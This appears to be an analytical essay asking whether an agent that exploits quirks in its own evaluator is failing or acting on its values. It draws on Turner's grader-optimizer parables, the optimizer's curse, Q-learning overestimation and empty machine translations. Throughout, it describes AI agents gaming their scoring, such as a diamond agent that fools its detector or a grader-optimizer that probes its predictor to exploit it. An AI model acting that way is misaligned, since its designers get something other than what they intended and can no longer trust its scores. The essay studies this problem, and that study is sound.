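# When an agent exploits its own evaluator, is it failing or acting on its values?

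## The puzzle and where it came from

In many theories of rational choice and many designs for artificial agents, an agent plans by scoring the options it thinks of and choosing the one that scores best. The part of the agent that assigns the scores may have quirks, and an agent that searches through enough plans may find one that scores very high only because of a quirk. An agent that carries out such a plan seems to have malfunctioned. But if the scores are what the agent values, it has carried out the plan it values most, and it is unclear what went wrong.

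The puzzle in this form came out of a debate in late 2022 among researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, started the debate with three linked essays on how an agent should and should not use evaluations of its own plans. Turner wrote them to talk other researchers out of certain designs, and the question of what counts as an error in an agent's own values came up along the way.

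### A diamond-making agent

Turner's essays use the example of an AI agent whose designers want it to make as many diamonds as it can. There is little doubt about what a diamond is, so any trouble is unlikely to come from a vague goal. The agent uses a model of the world to predict what would follow from a plan, and its evaluator turns that prediction into a number. An evaluator is the part of an agent that scores plans or outcomes and so guides its choices. Turner usually calls it a "grader".

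Search means generating candidate plans and choosing among them by score. It can be very modest. Someone with a free afternoon may think of three ways to spend it and pick the one that appeals most. The limiting case is argmax, the mathematical term for the input at which a function takes its highest value. If *P* is the set of all plans open to the agent and *E*(*p*) is the evaluator's score for plan *p*, an argmax agent carries out

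*p\** = argmax *E*(*p*), taken over every *p* in *P*.

If an agent can take any of ten actions at each step, *P* contains 10¹⁰⁰ plans of a hundred steps. No machine could examine that many, so argmax is an idealization of planning rather than a procedure an agent could follow. The idealization is appealing because considering one more plan does no harm if the evaluator scores it correctly, since the agent can ignore any plan worse than the best so far. But when scores contain mistakes, a wider search also finds more plans that the evaluator scores too highly, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

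Suppose the diamond agent's evaluator counts diamonds in the predicted future with a detector that has worked on every object anyone has tried. One of the 10¹⁰⁰ plans may fill warehouses with objects that aren't diamonds but trigger the detector more strongly than diamonds do. Such a plan is an exploit, meaning that it scores high because of how the evaluator works but would score low by the standard under discussion, which here is the number of real diamonds. The standard has to be stated each time because the same plan can be an exploit by one standard and excellent by another.

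A wiser evaluator may not help much. Turner imagines one made up of enhanced humans who think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan would yield, then write down a number. Turner argues that the space of possible plans is so large that some sequence of actions in it would impair the people studying it and lead them to stop early and return a huge number. This is a conjecture, and nobody has exhibited such a plan. An exception is an evaluator that gives 1 to a single plan, which its designers have spelled out in full, and 0 to all others, because it offers nothing to exploit. But its designers must already know what they want done, and Turner's worry concerns agents that people build to find plans they could not have found themselves.

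### The parable of the two children

The best-known illustration in the three essays is a parable that the last one, Turner's *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), takes up again. A mother wants her son, who goofs off at school, to take his education seriously, and she has the unrealistic power to choose what he will care about. Turner calls the son evaluation-child if she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and value-child if she makes him care about working hard and behaving well.

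Evaluation-child chooses his plans using a mental model of his mother. The model rates each plan for hard work and for good behavior, and he picks the plan with the highest total. Value-child rejects any plan that he foresees would involve him slacking off. At first nobody can tell the boys apart. Then evaluation-child gets smarter. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym, so he puts a little less effort into his work and a little more into being near the teacher. Later he works out how the model arrives at its ratings. Perhaps he discovers that if he covers a blackboard with a certain string of scribbles and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns ten million instead of the usual eight or nine, so he does that. Value-child could be just as clever, but he would have no reason to look for the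 scribbles, because they have nothing to do with working hard.

Turner calls an agent like evaluation-child a grader-optimizer, meaning that its main or only aim is to make an evaluator's output high. In December 2022, after some readers had taken the essays as an attack on all evaluators, Turner clarified that an agent can use an evaluator without being a grader-optimizer. For example, someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun is only using an evaluator. A grader-optimizer would be someone whose only goal is to find and carry out the plan they would rate as the most fun. That person would gladly accept a plan that was no fun at all if considering it produced a high enough rating.

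Grader-optimization is easily confused with tampering with a physical device and with the use of grades in training. A grader-optimizer need not tamper with any device, since its evaluator can be a mathematical function or the verdict Albert Einstein would have given if asked. The term describes how an agent makes decisions, regardless of how the agent was produced. An agent trained with grades may end up caring about diamonds and never considering grades.

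The line is harder to draw inside an actual planning procedure. Turner's essay sketches, in code, an agent that values diamonds. It begins with a plan to do nothing, samples five possible changes to the plan, predicts their consequences, and adopts a change if a component named "diamondShard" returns a higher number than before. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The agent uses a score to guide its search, but Turner does not class it as a grader-optimizer. The difference is supposed to lie in what the agent plans about. This one looks for ways to get diamonds and compares them by score, while a grader-optimizer looks for ways to raise the score. In discussion with readers, Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory general definition and gave examples instead. The examples are clear enough to work with, but without a definition, a reader who sees only a search and a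 scoring function in both agents will want to know why one is exploiting its evaluator and the other is pursuing what it values.

### Can a value be in error?

Evaluation-child's mother wanted hard work, so there is an obvious standard by which his scribbles fail. Value-child is the more difficult case. Suppose his own sense of what counts as hard work has a quirk, and he happens on a plan that triggers it. Turner allows that this can happen and calls it an upward error in evaluation. But an error has to be about something, and Turner's account of what values are makes it hard to say what this one is about.

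On that account, values are shards, which are learned influences on decisions that become active only in some situations. Turner developed the idea with Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, and CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) explains it with an example. A person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward center responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke or to spend time with the friend. After enough such events, the person has a lasting tendency to choose in favor of friendship. The Alignment Forum's reference page on *Shard Theory* also applies the word to artificial networks, and defines shards as computations that steer behavior and respond to context.

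Turner gives the example of candy, and describes valuing it as having thousands of small dispositions. One might make getting candy a subgoal when hunger is high, blood sugar is low and candy seems obtainable. A person who lost one of these dispositions, or had it at a different strength, would still value candy. Turner therefore doubts that it makes sense to call a shard perfect or imperfect. There is also nothing further behind the shards, such as an ideal measure of value for them to match.

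The same essay grants that an agent with a diamond shard might choose a plan because of "upwards evaluative noise", and holds that a reflective agent would want to avoid fooling its own evaluations. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the agent has no values beyond its shards, there seems to be no correct value from which their evaluations could deviate, and so nothing that would count as noise.

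In a footnote, Turner reports an exchange in which a correspondent raised this difficulty. The correspondent imagined someone defending an agent that searches for plans its shard scores highly, on the grounds that it cannot be searching for errors in the shard because "there is no such thing as an error in the shard". The correspondent did not think this excused the agent, since the humans who built it might still see a gap between its shard and what they wanted. Turner disputed that reply and also denied that agents with shards search for high shard output. Both objections concern what such agents do and whom it harms, so they do not settle whether a shard could be in error at all.

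Set out in steps, and with "evaluator" in place of "shard", the reasoning behind the objection goes like this:

1. The evaluator constitutes the agent's values.
2. A planning error is a choice that is bad by the agent's values.
3. So a plan that the evaluator scores highest cannot be an error.
4. So searching against one's own evaluator cannot be a malfunction.

An agent "searches against" an evaluator when it searches so widely, or with so much attention to how the evaluator works, that it finds plans that score well because of the evaluator's quirks.

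The argument has to allow for ordinary mistakes of fact. Value-child might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and ask a school friend to operate. He would die, and his choice would have been bad by everyone's standards, including his own. His mistake would be in predicting the operation's results. Had he foreseen them, he would have scored the plan very low. Premise 1 is therefore plausible only for the part of the agent that scores outcomes, and the puzzle is clearest when the agent's predictions are correct. If the diamond agent knows exactly what its warehouses will contain, down to the last atom, and its evaluator scores those contents higher than any quantity of diamonds, the agent has no false belief about the world to correct.

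### Three senses of failure

Both answers are appealing partly because the question "is it a failure?" combines three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the choice is a failure by the agent's own values. Another is whether it is a failure by the designer's. The people who built the diamond agent wanted diamonds and got something else, so it failed by their standards, whatever the agent values. A third is whether the evaluator is doing the job that training, or evolution in the case of an animal, shaped it to do. People judge bodily organs this way. A heart that stops pumping has failed as a heart, even though it has no values. A commenter on Turner's essay spoke of shards in similar terms, describing a working-hard shard as something optimized for working hard. If that is right, a shard that rewards scribbling on a blackboard has failed at its job, whether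 or not the scribbling conflicts with anything else the child values.

Cases in which the answers differ are easy to construct. Suppose that during training the diamond agent sometimes held a picture of diamonds up to its camera, and its designers, who could not tell the difference, rewarded it every time. The agent may learn an evaluator that gives pictures the highest score. If it later covers the world with pictures, it fails by its designers' standard but succeeds by its own. Whether it is functioning as it was trained to depends on how one describes the training, because the designers were trying to reinforce diamond-making but also reinforced showing pictures. Conversely, an agent that values quartz but mistakes diamonds for quartz might fill a warehouse with diamonds, failing by its own standard while doing what its designers wanted.

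The four-step argument concerns only whether the agent fails by its own values, because premise 2 defines a planning error in those terms. Even if every step is sound, the result may still be a disaster for the designers, and it remains open whether to call that the agent's failure or theirs. Step 4 does not follow if "malfunction" means that a part isn't performing its function, because an evaluator can depart from what training shaped it to do while the agent still chooses exactly what it values. Step 4 follows from step 3 only in the narrower sense that the search gives the agent nothing to regret, apart from the computation it uses.

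Even the narrower conclusion is surprising, because it would mean that evaluation-child and the diamond agent have made no mistake they could ever have reason to correct. Premise 2 mostly just defines "by the agent's lights", so step 3 follows if premise 1 is true. The answers disagree about premise 1, the claim that the evaluator constitutes the agent's values and is not merely the agent's estimate of something else it cares about.

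## How search selects the errors of an evaluator that estimates something

Premise 1 is false of many evaluators. A company that pays consultants to estimate the profit from several investments, and then makes the one with the highest estimate, wants the profit. If the investment loses money, nobody would say that the company got what it valued because the estimate was high. The consultants' model is an approximating evaluator, meaning that its scores estimate something else the agent cares about. Each score then has two parts:

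score = true value + error.

This division is useful only if something other than the score determines the true value. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision-analysis paper that named the effect, treats an option's true value as the figure an analysis would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate might come from a $50,000 study when the full calculation would cost millions.

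### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose the evaluator is unbiased, so that its errors average zero for every plan. One might expect the plan it ranks first to be worth, on average, what its score indicates. In fact that plan is usually worth less. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Write *V* for a plan's score and *μ* for its true value. Let *s* be the plan with the highest score, which the agent selects, and *t* the plan that is truly best. Then

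*V*ₛ − *μ*ₛ ≥ *V*ₛ − *μ*ₜ ≥ *V*ₜ − *μ*ₜ.

The first inequality holds because no plan is worth more than *t*, and the second because no plan scores higher than *s*. The expression on the right is the error in the score of *t*. The errors don't affect which plan is worth the most, so this error averages zero, like the error in any other plan's score. The expression on the left is the amount by which the selected plan's score exceeds its value. It is at least as large as the expression on the right, so it averages zero or more. Ties aside, it averages more than zero whenever the errors might make the agent select a plan other than *t*.

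Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, all worth exactly zero, and estimates with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who takes that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With ten options, the figure is 1.54. Equal options are the worst case, because every difference between their scores is error. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1 instead, the chooser finds the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original article gave the last figure as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. Errors that the options share do less damage. If the consultants overrate the growth of the whole market, they may raise every estimate equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

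In most decisions the options differ in value, so a high score partly reflects true value. Suppose 100 plans have true values that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator's errors follow the same distribution independently. The variances of value and error add, so the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.414. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.414 × 2.508, or about 3.55. Value and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so on average they each make up half of any given score. The winning plan's score therefore consists, on average, of about 1.77 of true value and 1.77 of error.

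| Plans searched | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average true value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

A wider search makes the overestimate bigger, but it also finds better plans. If the diamond agent from Turner's essays could search all 10¹⁰⁰ of its plans with an evaluator like this one, the top-scoring plan would score about 30 and be worth about 15, far more than anything a small search would find. So the agent should expect the chosen plan to be worth less than its score, but the optimizer's curse in its basic form is no reason to search fewer plans.

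The same arithmetic applies to some current AI methods. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) defines "reliability" as the share of a score's variance that comes from true quality, which is one half in the example above. It applies this measure to best-of-n sampling, where a program generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. An agent can also select errors without comparing many plans. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system that measures the effect of a single proposed change and adopts it if the effect looks positive. Suppose the change actually does harm of size *e*, and the measurement error has standard deviation *e*. About one such change in six will pass, and the measurements of those that pass will be too high by 1.53*e* on average. The planner that Turner sketched in code accepts changes in much the same way, so errors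 in its scores would have the same effect.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as evidence about a plan's value and to combine it, by Bayes' rule, with what the agent expected of such plans beforehand. If values and errors are normal and the average plan is worth 0, this comes to

corrected score = score × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error)).

The winning score of 3.55 shrinks by half to 1.77, which is what the plan is worth on average, and the disappointment disappears. (If the average plan is worth something other than 0, scores shrink toward that average.)

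Even unbiased scores need correcting. An evaluator is unbiased if its errors average to zero among plans with the same true value. But an agent choosing a plan knows the score and wants to infer the value. Among plans with the same high score, more are overestimated than underestimated, so the errors don't average to zero.

If every score is equally reliable, the correction shrinks them all by the same factor, and the agent chooses the same plan as before but expects less from it. If some scores are less reliable than others, the ranking can change. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. One plan scores 3.5 with an error variance of 9, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. The first shrinks to 3.5 × 1/10 = 0.35, and the second to 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, so the agent should take the second.

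A commenter on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* made up a game that shows how ignoring this can lead to a worse choice. One box had an accurate label and held 50 coins. Nine others held 45 coins each, but their labels could be off by as much as 19 in either direction and ranged from 36 to 60. Anyone who chose the box marked 60 because it had the highest label would have got five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box held.

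### When the model of the errors is wrong

The correction requires the agent to know how large the errors are and how they are distributed. In the notes, Ben-Haim asks where anyone is supposed to get those distributions. In the example with two plans, if the agent wrongly believes that the first plan's error variance is also 0.25, that plan's corrected score is 2.8 instead of 0.35, and the agent chooses it.

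Another commenter on the blog post objected that the remedy only replaces one set of estimates with another, which leaves the chooser with the same problem. This is too pessimistic if the error model is right, because each corrected score then equals the average value of the plans with that score, and choosing the highest introduces no further bias. But the objection is correct if the error model is wrong, because the corrected score is still the output of an evaluator, and a search for high corrected scores will favor plans whose errors are larger than the model allows for.

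How much this matters depends on how often very large errors occur. We can add a rare fault to the example in which values and errors both have standard deviation 1. For one plan in a thousand, the evaluator makes an additional error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The scores are still unbiased, and a test on a few dozen plans would probably not reveal the fault. A search through 100 plans chooses one with a faulty score only about 5% of the time. Across all such searches, the chosen plan is worth about 1.7 on average, only slightly less than without the fault.

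With 10,000 plans, about ten have the fault, and one of them gets the highest score more than 99% of the time. The highest score averages about 150. An agent that still halves its scores will expect a value of 75, but the average true value of the chosen plan is below 0.05. Going from 100 plans to 10,000 raised the value of the chosen plan from 1.77 to 2.72 when errors were purely normal, but with the fault, the same increase removes nearly all of the chosen plan's value.

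The difference lies in what best explains an extreme score. When values and errors are both normal with the same spread, a very high score most likely comes from a good plan combined with a large error in its favor. But if errors can be far larger than any true value, a very high score almost certainly comes from an error alone and is almost no evidence of the plan's value. An agent that knew about the fault could use Bayes' rule to correct for it. A score of 5 would then correspond to an expected value of about 2.5, and a score of 7 to only about 0.9, because so few fault-free plans score that high. The agent should therefore prefer the plan that scores 5. But it has to know about a fault that affects one plan in a thousand, and nobody has noticed the quirks in Turner's examples.

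Ordinary accuracy checks may not reveal such a problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which analysts estimate the effect of a treatment at doses between 0 and 1, then choose the dose with the best predicted outcome. The data come from randomized treatment, the model is accurate and well calibrated, and the analysts evaluate their choice on held-out data. Yet the gap between the predicted and real outcomes can be arbitrarily large, and the chosen dose can have no real benefit. The model has the wrong form, and its errors lie where there is little data, so they barely affect its average accuracy. But the dose with the best predicted outcome is in that region. The example is artificial, though the paper argues that simple estimators such as linear regression behave similarly when there are many variables.

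### Overestimation in Q-learning

Computer scientists have known for decades that a machine can exploit its own estimates in this way. Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it receives a reward *r*, finds itself in a new situation *s′*, and moves its estimate toward

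*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), taken over every action *a′*,

where *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is supposed to stand for the value of the best next action. But the program takes it over estimates, so it tends to be too high, for the same reason that the best of 100 plans disappoints. The inflated figure then becomes part of the estimate for the previous situation, and so the overestimates spread.

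Van Hasselt demonstrated this with roulette in *Double Q-learning* (2010). A Q-learning program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing, which earns nothing and is the best choice. After 100,000 rounds of updating its estimate for every action, the program estimated the value of every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a different schedule for the size of the updates, its estimates were still about $9.60.

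The correction uses two sets of estimates, each learned from separate experience. One set picks the action that looks best, and the other estimates that action's value. The first set may have picked the action because it overestimated the value, but the second set has no tendency to repeat that error. In the example with 100 plans, a second independent evaluator would give the winner an average score of 1.77, its true value. The second score doesn't make the winner a better plan, but in Q-learning more accurate estimates do lead to better choices later, because the program builds its other estimates from them. The method can also underestimate. If the first set sometimes picks an inferior action, the second set's estimate will on average be lower than the value of the best action.

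Five years later, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, tested a much larger system, DQN ("deep Q-network"), which had learned to play 49 Atari video games by Q-learning with a neural network. They compared the network's estimates with the rewards it went on to collect, and found overestimation in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates became extremely high, and the program's scores fell as the estimates rose. The researchers' modified version, Double DQN, chose actions with the current network and valued them with an older copy. The median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Overestimation did not always hurt performance, as DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its future rewards.

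The Atari games were deterministic, so the errors came from the network's imperfect fit to the true values, not from random rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't involve probability. Suppose that *m* actions are equally good, that the errors in their estimates add up to zero, and that the average squared error is *C*. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(*C*/(*m* − 1)). With ten actions and *C* = 1, that is at least one third. Errors therefore don't need to be random for search to select them. The evaluator only needs to overrate some plans more than others, as the diamond agent's detector may do because of a fixed quirk.

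Later work has reduced the problem without removing it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games, because an older copy of a network shares most of its errors. Training two sets of estimates reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47. Giving each set its own network often turned overestimation into underestimation, and the program played slightly worse than when the two sets shared most of one network. Another widely used method, taking the lower of two estimates, can also underestimate, as *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) notes. Researchers were still proposing new corrections in 2026, including one in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*.

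### The empty translation

In machine translation, researchers have been able to run a complete argmax search and look at the result. A neural translation model of the late 2010s gave every possible string of words a probability of being the translation of a given sentence. It calculated this word by word, including the probability at each point that the translation ended there. The translation program looked for the most probable string. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more strings of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe, so programs used beam search, which extends a small number of promising partial translations and drops the rest.

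Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly for the translation to which a model assigns the highest probability. Each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so their program could abandon a partial translation once its probability fell below that of the best complete one found so far. They translated 2,169 English sentences into German this way and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

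Beam search with ten partial translations scored 30.3, although it missed the most probable string for 57.7% of the sentences. Exact search always found the most probable string but scored 2.1. That string was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than about 40 words or word fragments. In three other models, the empty string was the most probable for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences.

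Patching the score helped only partly. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations less than a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the new top-scoring translations were still less than half as long as the source. Dividing each translation's score by its length corrected the lengths, but on the half of the test set where they tried this, exact search reached a BLEU score of 36.4, compared with 37.0 for beam search using the unpatched score.

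*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) attributes part of this preference to label smoothing, a training technique that lowers the probability of each correct word by about five percentage points. The reduction applies at every word, so it affects a long translation far more than the empty one. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) found that a Chinese–English model gave the empty string the highest probability for 57.7% of 2,002 sentences, and offers a more general explanation. The probability of the empty string stays near 1 in 10,000 however long the sentence is, while the number of acceptable translations grows quickly with length. If a sentence has 100,000 acceptable translations, all equally probable, none can have a probability above 1 in 100,000. The empty string is then more probable than any one of them, even if the model gives acceptable translations a combined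 probability of 99.99%.

If that is right, the case differs from Q-learning. A *Q* value estimates future reward, and the program uses it that way. A translation model's probabilities estimate how likely a string is to appear as the translation in data like its training data, but the search uses them as if they measured quality. The empty string's score may be only slightly wrong as an estimate of that likelihood, even though choosing the empty string is an exploit when the goal is a good translation. Even perfectly accurate probabilities might not prevent this exploit.

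The explanation also implies that the problem should disappear in tasks with few acceptable answers. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that produce inflected forms of words, such as "walked" from "walk". The empty string was almost never the most probable output, and a simple search that took the most probable symbol at each step often found the most probable output overall.

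### Where the argument from premise 1 fails

In each of these cases, people could check the scores against something else by working out the odds of a roulette bet, adding up the points a program won at Atari, or reading the translation. So it makes sense to call the exploit a failure by the standard the scores were supposed to serve. The same is true whenever we can distinguish an estimate from what it estimates. Premise 1 is false of an evaluator that produces such an estimate, so step 3 doesn't follow, and an agent that cares about the thing estimated has reason to regret the plan that scored highest.

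Most of the errors described here were wrong predictions about profits, coins or future rewards. The diamond agent that knows exactly what its warehouses will contain makes no such error. Its score for those contents can be too high only if an outcome's score is also an estimate of something, and it is much less obvious what the score would be estimating.

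## What could make an evaluator's score wrong

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about philosophy and AI, described facing this difficulty himself when he commented on Turner's essays. He wrote that a wider search might bring him better plans but might also lead him to do something terrible. He thought he could either control how widely he searches or improve his evaluation process so that wide searches become less risky. Vivek Hebbar, an alignment researcher, responded to the second suggestion by asking, “Improve it with respect to what?”

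To improve an evaluator, we need a standard for judging whether its scores are right or wrong. If a score forecasts profit, the standard is the actual profit. If it expresses how much an agent values an outcome that the agent foresees correctly, there are several candidate standards, some from the 2022 debate and some from older work in philosophy. Which plans count as exploits depends on the standard.

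### The facts about what will happen

An evaluator that looks ahead does two jobs. A predictor works out what would follow from a plan, and a scorer gives that outcome a number. If *W*(*p*) is the predicted outcome of plan *p*, and *U* is the scorer, then

*E*(*p*) = *U*(*W*(*p*)).

Write *A*(*p*) for the outcome the plan would actually have. The error in the plan's score is then

*U*(*W*(*p*)) − *U*(*A*(*p*)).

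Suppose the scorer gives one point per diamond, and the predictor expects 5,000 diamonds from a mine that holds 200. The score is 4,800 points too high. The scorer appears in both terms, so its own quirks never count as errors. One commenter in the debate had this picture in mind, and held that such an evaluator can be mistaken about consequences but not about the scores it gives them. (When outcomes are uncertain, the evaluator averages over them, and the comparison should be with the average that better-informed probabilities would give. A bet at good odds isn't a mistake just because it loses.)

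By this standard, a plan is an exploit if it scores high because of a false prediction. Turner's example is a plan to simulate a malign superintelligence, which then tricks the agent into expecting a huge number of diamonds. The split also helps distinguish two kinds of agent. An agent that cares about outcomes wants *U*(*A*(*p*)) to be high, so it has a reason to repair its predictor. A grader-optimizer wants *E*(*p*) to be high and, as the same commenter pointed out, would study the predictor to exploit it.

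The line between predictor and scorer depends on how the agent describes outcomes. Suppose a plan will fill ten warehouses with glass. If the predictor outputs "ten warehouses of diamonds", the agent has made a false prediction. If the predictor instead gives the position of every atom, and the scorer counts the glass as diamonds, the agent has made no false prediction. The agent chooses the same plan in both cases, possibly because of the same quirk.

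Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, described a case that no prediction could settle. A diamond-making AI finds a way to save energy that leaves some impurities in its stones. It runs so many factories that even a 0.001% gain matters, but it is unsure how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. It could know the exact composition of every stone and still be unsure. Another participant guessed that the AI would accept roughly the level of impurity it knew of when it first formed the concept of a diamond. That may predict the AI's behavior well, but it doesn't show whether a laxer limit would be a mistake.

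The split may not exist in people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a robot whose software has a slot containing the instruction to maximize paperclips. Engineers could make the robot smarter and better informed without changing what's in the slot. Carlsmith doubts that humans have anything like it, because our beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together. If so, we can't always say which part of a person's bad decision was a false prediction.

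### Hindsight

Another commenter suggested comparing a person's estimate of how good a plan is beforehand with their judgment of how good it was afterwards. For example, someone may be convinced that he would like coffee, then try it and find it disgusting. He may have been right about everything in the cup and wrong only about how he would rate it.

The scorer can then be wrong, because the score before the event becomes an estimate of the score after it. The earlier evaluator is therefore an approximating one, and premise 1 is false of it. Hindsight can show that the earlier score was too high or too low. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009), an article on what makes a life go well, describes a woman who overrates marrying her high school sweetheart. She is desperate to marry him, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. Sobel also imagines someone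 who underrates pineapple, having never tasted it and having no desire to, but who would love it.

Scoring a plan again in hindsight is a useful check only if the later score doesn't contain the same error as the first, just as a second set of estimates helps in Q-learning only if its errors differ from those of the first. If the diamond agent uses one detector both to score the plan and to inspect the finished warehouses, a quirk in the detector will affect both scores. Some plans also make a later score impossible. Value-child's brain surgery, for example, would have killed him.

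A worse problem arises when the outcome changes the evaluator. Carlsmith imagines machines that induce bliss. People who regularly spend time in them come to regard that time as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. Suppose someone knows the machine would have this effect on them but now cares more about other things. If hindsight is the standard, this person undervalues the machine today. But the same standard would also justify taking an addictive drug, or any plan that changes the evaluator into someone who approves of the result. We would have to exclude cases in which the experience corrupted the evaluator's judgment, and we can't identify those cases by hindsight.

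### Regret

Dai's own answer to Hebbar was that he has done things he later regretted, having rated them highly in ways he no longer endorses. He takes this as evidence that some plans exploit his evaluations. He has also watched other people do obviously crazy things, and has seen people, himself included, fall for propaganda. He concludes that he could talk himself into a bad idea of his own. He evaluates plans using a mixture of gut feeling, explicit reasoning, philosophy and remembered conclusions. To improve this process, he looks for patterns in past mistakes, thinks through ethical dilemmas, tries to resolve conflicts between its parts, and talks to selected people.

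This sort of regret doesn't require a disappointing outcome. A young man might foresee every consequence of taking revenge on a rival family, including how he would feel the next day, then do it and be proud of it for years. At forty, he rejects the idea of honor that made revenge look good. By Dai's standard, the plan still exploited a way of evaluating that he has since given up.

An advantage of this account is that it needs no final or perfect set of values, only a comparison between how someone evaluated things then and how they do now. But regret is only as reliable as the change of mind that produced it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She will regret the money she gave to charity if she reads it, and remain glad of it if she doesn't.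 If later disavowal decides what was a mistake, then whether her donations exploited her evaluator depends on whether she goes on to read the novel.

Some exploits also prevent the regret that would expose them. If a plan leaves an agent unable or unwilling to reflect, the agent will never disavow the plan. Dai acknowledges that the people he has seen doing crazy things may never regret them. He calls those things crazy anyway, so he must be relying on something besides regret.

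It would be a mistake to reject the account for this reason, because regret can be good evidence of error even if it isn't what makes something an error. Someone who has often disavowed their past evaluations has reason to expect that some of their present ones are wrong too.

### Wanting to be moved by something else

An agent can also reject one of its own evaluations while acting on it. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the example of an unwilling addict, who wants to take a drug and also wants to abstain, but wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt called this last desire a second-order volition, meaning a desire about which desire should lead to action. When the addict takes the drug, he does what he most strongly wants, but something has gone wrong by his own standards. This is true even though he has no false beliefs, and whether or not he later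 regrets it.

In the terms used here, the drug gets the highest score, and the agent objects to the part of its evaluator that produced the score. Turner relies on a similar idea in an example about a man who is kind and considerate except in one vacation home, where he becomes angry and abusive. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the influence, which Turner calls an "unendorsed value". On Turner's account, though, the anger is a shard like any other, so it is the one that should go only because of a further attitude the man has.

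Gary Watson, another philosopher, asked in 1975 why the further attitude should have any special authority. A desire about desires is still a desire, so adding one to the addict's conflict only adds another competing desire. The addict might also not care which of his second-order desires wins, just as some people don't care which of their first-order desires does. We could look for a third-order desire to settle the matter, but then we would need a fourth. Frankfurt held that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire, which Watson found arbitrary. Sobel notes that Michael Smith later made a related argument, that desire-based theories give no reason to favor second-order desires over whichever desire is strongest.

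Carlsmith describes Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Most of us would side with the wish, but that may be because cruelty is bad, not because the wish is a higher-order desire. If Harriet were kind and wished she were crueler, few people would say that her kindness was the error.

Watson's alternative was to distinguish what an agent is moved to do from what it judges worth doing. The addict's craving moves him, but he doesn't think satisfying it is worth anything. This explains what is wrong without ranking desires by order, and it fits an agent whose motives and judgments of worth have different sources. In such an agent, the evaluator that drives choice can be judged against the agent's judgment of worth. But Watson's distinction doesn't explain what makes that judgment correct.

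Neither view is much help with simple agents, either. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature with no preferences about which of its desires should move it to act. A wanton addict does not fault himself, whether or not he takes the drug.

### Idealized values

Hebbar proposed that the agent's allegiance is to an idealized utility function, which assigns each outcome the value the agent would give it under improved conditions such as full information and careful reflection. The agent's actual evaluator approximates this function with rules of thumb. Hebbar's example was AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's notion of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were.

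If this is right, the optimizer's curse applies to scorers as well as predictors. The error in a plan's score is *E*(*p*) − *U*ᵢ(*p*), where *U*ᵢ is the idealized function, and a wide search will favor plans for which this difference is large. An agent would therefore have reason to replace its evaluator with a better approximation of *U*ᵢ. It could also use its current evaluator to judge that a wide search is unwise.

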